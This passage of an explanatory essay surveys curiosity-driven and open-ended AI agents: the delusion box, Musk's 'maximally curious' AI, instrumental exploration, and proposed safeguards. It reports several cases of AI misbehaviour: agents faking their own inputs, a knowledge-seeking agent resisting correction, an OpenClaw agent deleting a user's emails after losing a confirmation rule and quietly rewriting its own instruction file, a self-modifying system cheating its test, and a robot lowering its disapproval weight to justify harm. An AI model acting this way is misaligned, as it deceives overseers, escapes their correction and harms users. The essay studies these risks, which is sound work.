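If honest work earns a reward of 0.5, the agent turns to the box once it is two-thirds sure the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure. Raising the reward for honest work only delays the cheating, unless honest work already earns the maximum.

The goal-seeking agent needs even less reason to try the box. In Ring and Orseau's set-up, each step of delay halves the value of success. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes one, faking it is worth 512 times as much, so the agent would try the box even if it thought there was only a 1-in-500 chance that the box existed.

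The knowledge-seeking agent starts with a set of possible worlds, each with a probability, and discards those that conflict with what it has observed. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total probability of the worlds that still fit its history $h$. Suppose it knows it has a box and is choosing among four equally likely maps of the building outside. If it programs the box to show a starry sky, it will see stars whichever map is correct, so it rules out nothing. If it opens a door that exists on only two of the maps, $\rho$ falls from 1 to 0.5. A second well-chosen door would reduce it to 0.25. The box only hinders the agent, because it can't see any doors while the box shows stars.

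The prediction-seeking agent does the opposite, although its aim also sounds like a love of knowledge. It tries to make its observations match its expectations, and the easiest way to do that is to stop looking at the world.

### An agent too perfect to build

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI, but their argument is quite idealised. Their agents consider every world a computer program could describe, and Ring and Orseau do not assume that any computer could run such agents. They present most of their results as "statements" with supporting "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows how its environment will respond, though they expect a learning agent to end up behaving similarly.

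A real agent might find ways to fool itself that this perfect one could not. It could give the box a program that scrambles numbers in a way too complicated for the agent to follow, and then be surprised by the output even though it wrote the program. An agent like those of Burda and colleagues also learns from a curiosity reward that separate code calculates. If the agent found a way to overwrite that reward, it would be in the same position as any other reward-seeking agent.

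A perfect knowledge-seeking agent could be dangerous too. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. Under certain conditions, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, since the delusion box supplies full reward for as long as that code survives. The knowledge-seeking agent must do more than survive, because survival alone teaches it nothing new, but it still has to prevent changes to its code so that it can keep choosing actions intelligently. It would therefore leave the delusion box alone but might resist an engineer who tried to correct it.

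In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau describes the agent as completely autonomous because nobody has to define its tasks by giving rewards. This is escape in the first sense, though the agent's utility function stays fixed. He also proves that, for certain ways of weighing the future, the agent's behaviour approaches the optimum in the long run. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), he says that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent can't satisfy by faking its inputs.

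Orseau also acknowledges in the interview that the 2011 agent works only in worlds without randomness. In other worlds it could stare at a badly tuned television forever, which is the noisy-television problem again. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, define a successor that does not mistake noise for information. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the earlier agent seeks entropy, or improbable observations, while the later one seeks information about which world it is in. The two goals are the same in a world without chance, but only the entropy-seeking agent would value the flips of a coin it knows to be fair.

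Orseau and colleagues prove that the newer agent avoids actions that lead into traps, where it could learn no more. By similar reasoning, it might avoid destroying something it had not finished studying. Elon Musk has made a similar but much less formal argument about people.

### More interesting than rocks

In July 2023, Musk launched the AI company xAI and said he wanted its models to be "maximally curious". He thought such an AI would be pro-humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023), and he compared humanity with all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system (CMSWire). Dezeen, citing Reuters, describes this approach as an alternative to programming an AI with morality.

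Musk has since said that AI development should rest on "truth, beauty, and curiosity", ThePrint reports. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see where humanity goes. He argued that eliminating people would free up material for only slightly more robots, all identical, and the AI would lose everything it could have learned from humanity's future. He called these probabilities rather than certainties. He also said he didn't expect people to stay in control of an AI far more intelligent than they are.

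The best part of this argument is its appeal to diminishing returns. The millionth copy of a robot teaches an AI almost nothing, so an AI that wanted to learn would have little reason to replace people with more copies. But if a curious AI could learn most of what it wanted from a thousand people, it would also have little reason to keep all eight billion.

Dwarkesh Patel, the host, asked whether people are really the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk replied that they are more interesting than rocks. When Patel suggested that the AI could turn people into something more interesting still, Musk said only that most of what colonises the galaxy will be robots. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that rocks are the wrong comparison, since an AI that maximises interest would compare people with everything it could make in their place.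 It could also make robots that differ from one another.

Suppose the AI expects the following amounts of new information from a valley over the next century:

| Use of the valley | New information |
|---|---|
| Bare rock | 1 |
| A human town | 100 |
| A thousand new species of machine competing for sunlight | 500 |

Musk's comparison covers only the first two rows. The numbers are invented, and people might be the best option, but nobody has given a reason to expect that.

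Mowshowitz also points out that understanding the universe and finding it interesting are different aims. An AI that wants to predict where humanity will go would find this easiest if humanity went nowhere. The prediction-seeking agent makes prediction easier by hiding the complicated world behind a box, and this AI would do so by making the world itself simpler. An information-seeking agent would not have this motive, so Musk's claim depends on which formula for curiosity engineers use.

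Even if people were the most interesting things in the universe, this would not secure their welfare. Dazed (2023) notes that human curiosity about nature hasn't stopped people from destroying rainforests and wiping out species. An AI could learn more from a famine than from an ordinary harvest, and one that wanted to know how isolation affects children might isolate some. Mowshowitz doubts that people would enjoy living in a world an AI had arranged to make them as interesting as possible. When Patel compared humanity's prospects with those of chimpanzees, Musk answered that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees. Such zones can keep a species alive without giving the animals any say in where the boundaries lie.

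### Exploring without curiosity

Musk's argument also requires the AI to value learning for its own sake. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that an AI could explore very well without valuing it that way. He says people confuse three things: curiosity as something we enjoy and care about, curiosity as a drive that evolution gave us, and the behaviour that helps anyone find things out. A capable AI will need the behaviour, but it could get it by reasoning that it has to investigate something to reach another goal.

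Take a robot that only wants to deliver coffee as fast as possible. Its usual route takes 10 minutes. A second route is equally likely to take 4 minutes or 20, and checking a map to find out costs 1 minute. If it checks, its expected time is

$$1 + 0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 10 = 8 \text{ minutes}$$

so it checks. Now suppose the second route takes either 9 minutes or 20. Checking would give an expected time of $1 + 0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 10 = 10.5$ minutes, so the robot takes its usual route and never finds out. The map would have given it one bit of information in both cases. An information-seeking agent would value the two bits equally, while this robot values information only when it saves time. An AI of this kind might study people closely for years and lose all interest once it had what it needed.

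Soares also thinks that keeping people around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive, but he treats this as a separate point.

Commenters on his essay disagree about how likely AI systems are to be curious. One argues that curiosity suits animals because they have short lives and can't copy what others have learned directly into their brains. Robots in a fleet could share everything they experienced, so, on this argument, the fleet could explore without any robot being curious, even if each one stubbornly acted on a single theory until it succeeded or broke. Another commenter expects powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives by default, because such drives give a learner useful feedback before it is clever enough to plan its own investigations. The experiments on Montezuma's Revenge support the second view for agents that learn from scratch. They are weaker evidence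 about a system that starts out with most of what people have written.

### Creativity against control

An engineer who builds an agent that keeps producing new things will have trouble predicting whether those things are safe. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, trace the difficulty to gaps between three levels. The ideal objective is what the designer hopes for, including safety. The explicit incentives are what the search for new agents selects for. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary training, the designer tries to translate the ideal objective directly into a reward, but in an open-ended search the designer can only guess which conditions will lead to something good, much as a government tries to encourage invention by changing the rules of an economy.

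Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard every gap as a fault. Evolution selected for reproduction, but people used reason to question the desires it gave them, and came to care about justice and creativity. A designer might therefore want agents that "transcend" their incentives. This is close to escape in the fourth sense, and it could just as easily be harmful as beneficial, since an agent able to question its incentives could also question a safety rule. Ecoffet and colleagues mention that a search might be more likely to produce agents that share our views of right and wrong if objective moral truths exist, but philosophers disagree about whether they do.

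Examples from biology give mixed evidence about control. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. Cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and had no effect on the pest. The fox breeders could choose which animals to breed in every generation, but nobody could take back the toads after their release. The comparison favours systems that people can keep correcting, at least while those systems are contained.

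Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that open-ended systems are unpredictable because, under Hughes and colleagues' definition, their products must stay novel. An inspector who approves the first hundred compounds from an automated chemistry laboratory may therefore know little about the ten-thousandth. But unpredictable products aren't necessarily harmful. A music-composing program could surprise its listeners forever without endangering anyone, and Sheth and colleagues would allow more freedom in art and games than in medicine or robotics.

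They also describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two makes the third worse. This is plausible for a system that already makes the best use of its safeguards, but too strong as a general rule. A faster and more accurate inspection could make the chemistry laboratory safer without slowing it down or making its compounds less novel.

Sheth and colleagues' main example of failure is an OpenClaw agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, which had been told to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software compressed it and lost this instruction. The agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. It was pursuing an ordinary task, not novelty, so the incident is better evidence about long-running agents than about curious ones. In another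 incident they cite, OpenClaw set up a nightly job that added new instructions to the file guiding its own behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks. That is closer to escape in the third sense, but it doesn't suggest that such an escape makes an agent safer.

An open-ended system can also cheat on a fixed test. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly modifies its own code. When the researchers tried using it to stop AI agents from falsely claiming to have run tools, one version scored highly on the test without solving the problem. Such cheating was more common when the system could see the code that checked for false claims, so the researchers kept that code hidden.

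### Keeping exploration within limits

Sheth and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- People or cheap automatic monitors check each product, and pass doubtful ones to a more capable inspector.
- The system explores only within a fixed distance of behaviour already known to be safe.
- A budget limits how complex its products can be or how much they can change at each step.
- Some rules hold in every situation.
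- Evaluators test the system throughout its life, and update the tests as it changes.

The second safeguard shows how hard the trade-off is to avoid. Suppose a robot may try any behaviour that is at most one unit away from the set of behaviours known to be safe. If that set never grows, the robot will eventually run out of new things to try. If each approved behaviour is added to the set, 100 approvals could take the robot 100 units from where it started, and its safety would then depend on the inspector having made no serious mistake in any of them.

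Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations, but they suggest ways to study the problem while little is at stake. Researchers could copy an open-ended system partway through a run, let the copies continue with different random numbers, and measure how far they diverge. They could also have a novelty-seeking robot look for as many behaviours as possible without ever crashing into a wall. A robot usually learns what a crash is by crashing, so this would test whether it can predict danger in situations it has never met.

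### Checking a new goal

These safeguards mostly concern what a system makes or does. In *What if*, Rolf and Crook instead consider how a robot could check a new goal before pursuing it. They argue that robots that create their own goals would need some ethical check, not that anyone should build such robots. Their examples include a household robot whose owner sends it to fetch cash from a bank. At home it is allowed to take any object its owner wants, so it may not recognize that stealing the money is wrong.

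They doubt that a list of rules would be enough. Designers who could foresee every ethical problem could also list every goal, so the robot would not need to create its own. Simple rules also fail when every option does some harm, and longer lists tend to contain contradictions.

Rolf and Crook would instead give the robot a value system with two kinds of motive. Some concern the robot itself, such as staying in operation or satisfying its curiosity. Others are social, such as empathy, obedience and the need for acceptance, and the robot learns what satisfies these social motives from people's reactions. It predicts which future states would be most valuable, and the best becomes a candidate goal. The robot evaluates its owner's orders in the same way.

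One of their examples is a robot that notices how much its owner dislikes the neighbours' barking dog and considers silencing it, perhaps by injuring it. In a simplified version of their scheme, the robot could score a goal by

$$V = b - w\,c$$

where $b$ is the expected benefit, $c$ is the disapproval it expects from people, and $w$ is the weight it gives to disapproval. If $b$ is 5, $c$ is 20 and $w$ is 1, the goal scores −15 and the robot rejects it. But a robot that had never seen how people react to cruelty might estimate $c$ at 1, score the goal at 4, and go after the dog. New goals are the ones for which the robot has least experience to draw on. Learning from people has another drawback, which Rolf and Crook acknowledge. They cite Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to show that people behave unethically in some social settings, and a robot that wanted acceptance could pick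 up the same behaviour.

The robot's estimate of $c$ changes as it learns, but the designer decides that disapproval counts and chooses $w$, so the check is itself a fixed rule. Deutsch considers such limits on a thinking mind harmful. But if the robot could revise $w$ as freely as its other opinions, it could approve its plan for the dog by lowering $w$ below 0.25, even while correctly predicting that everyone would be appalled.
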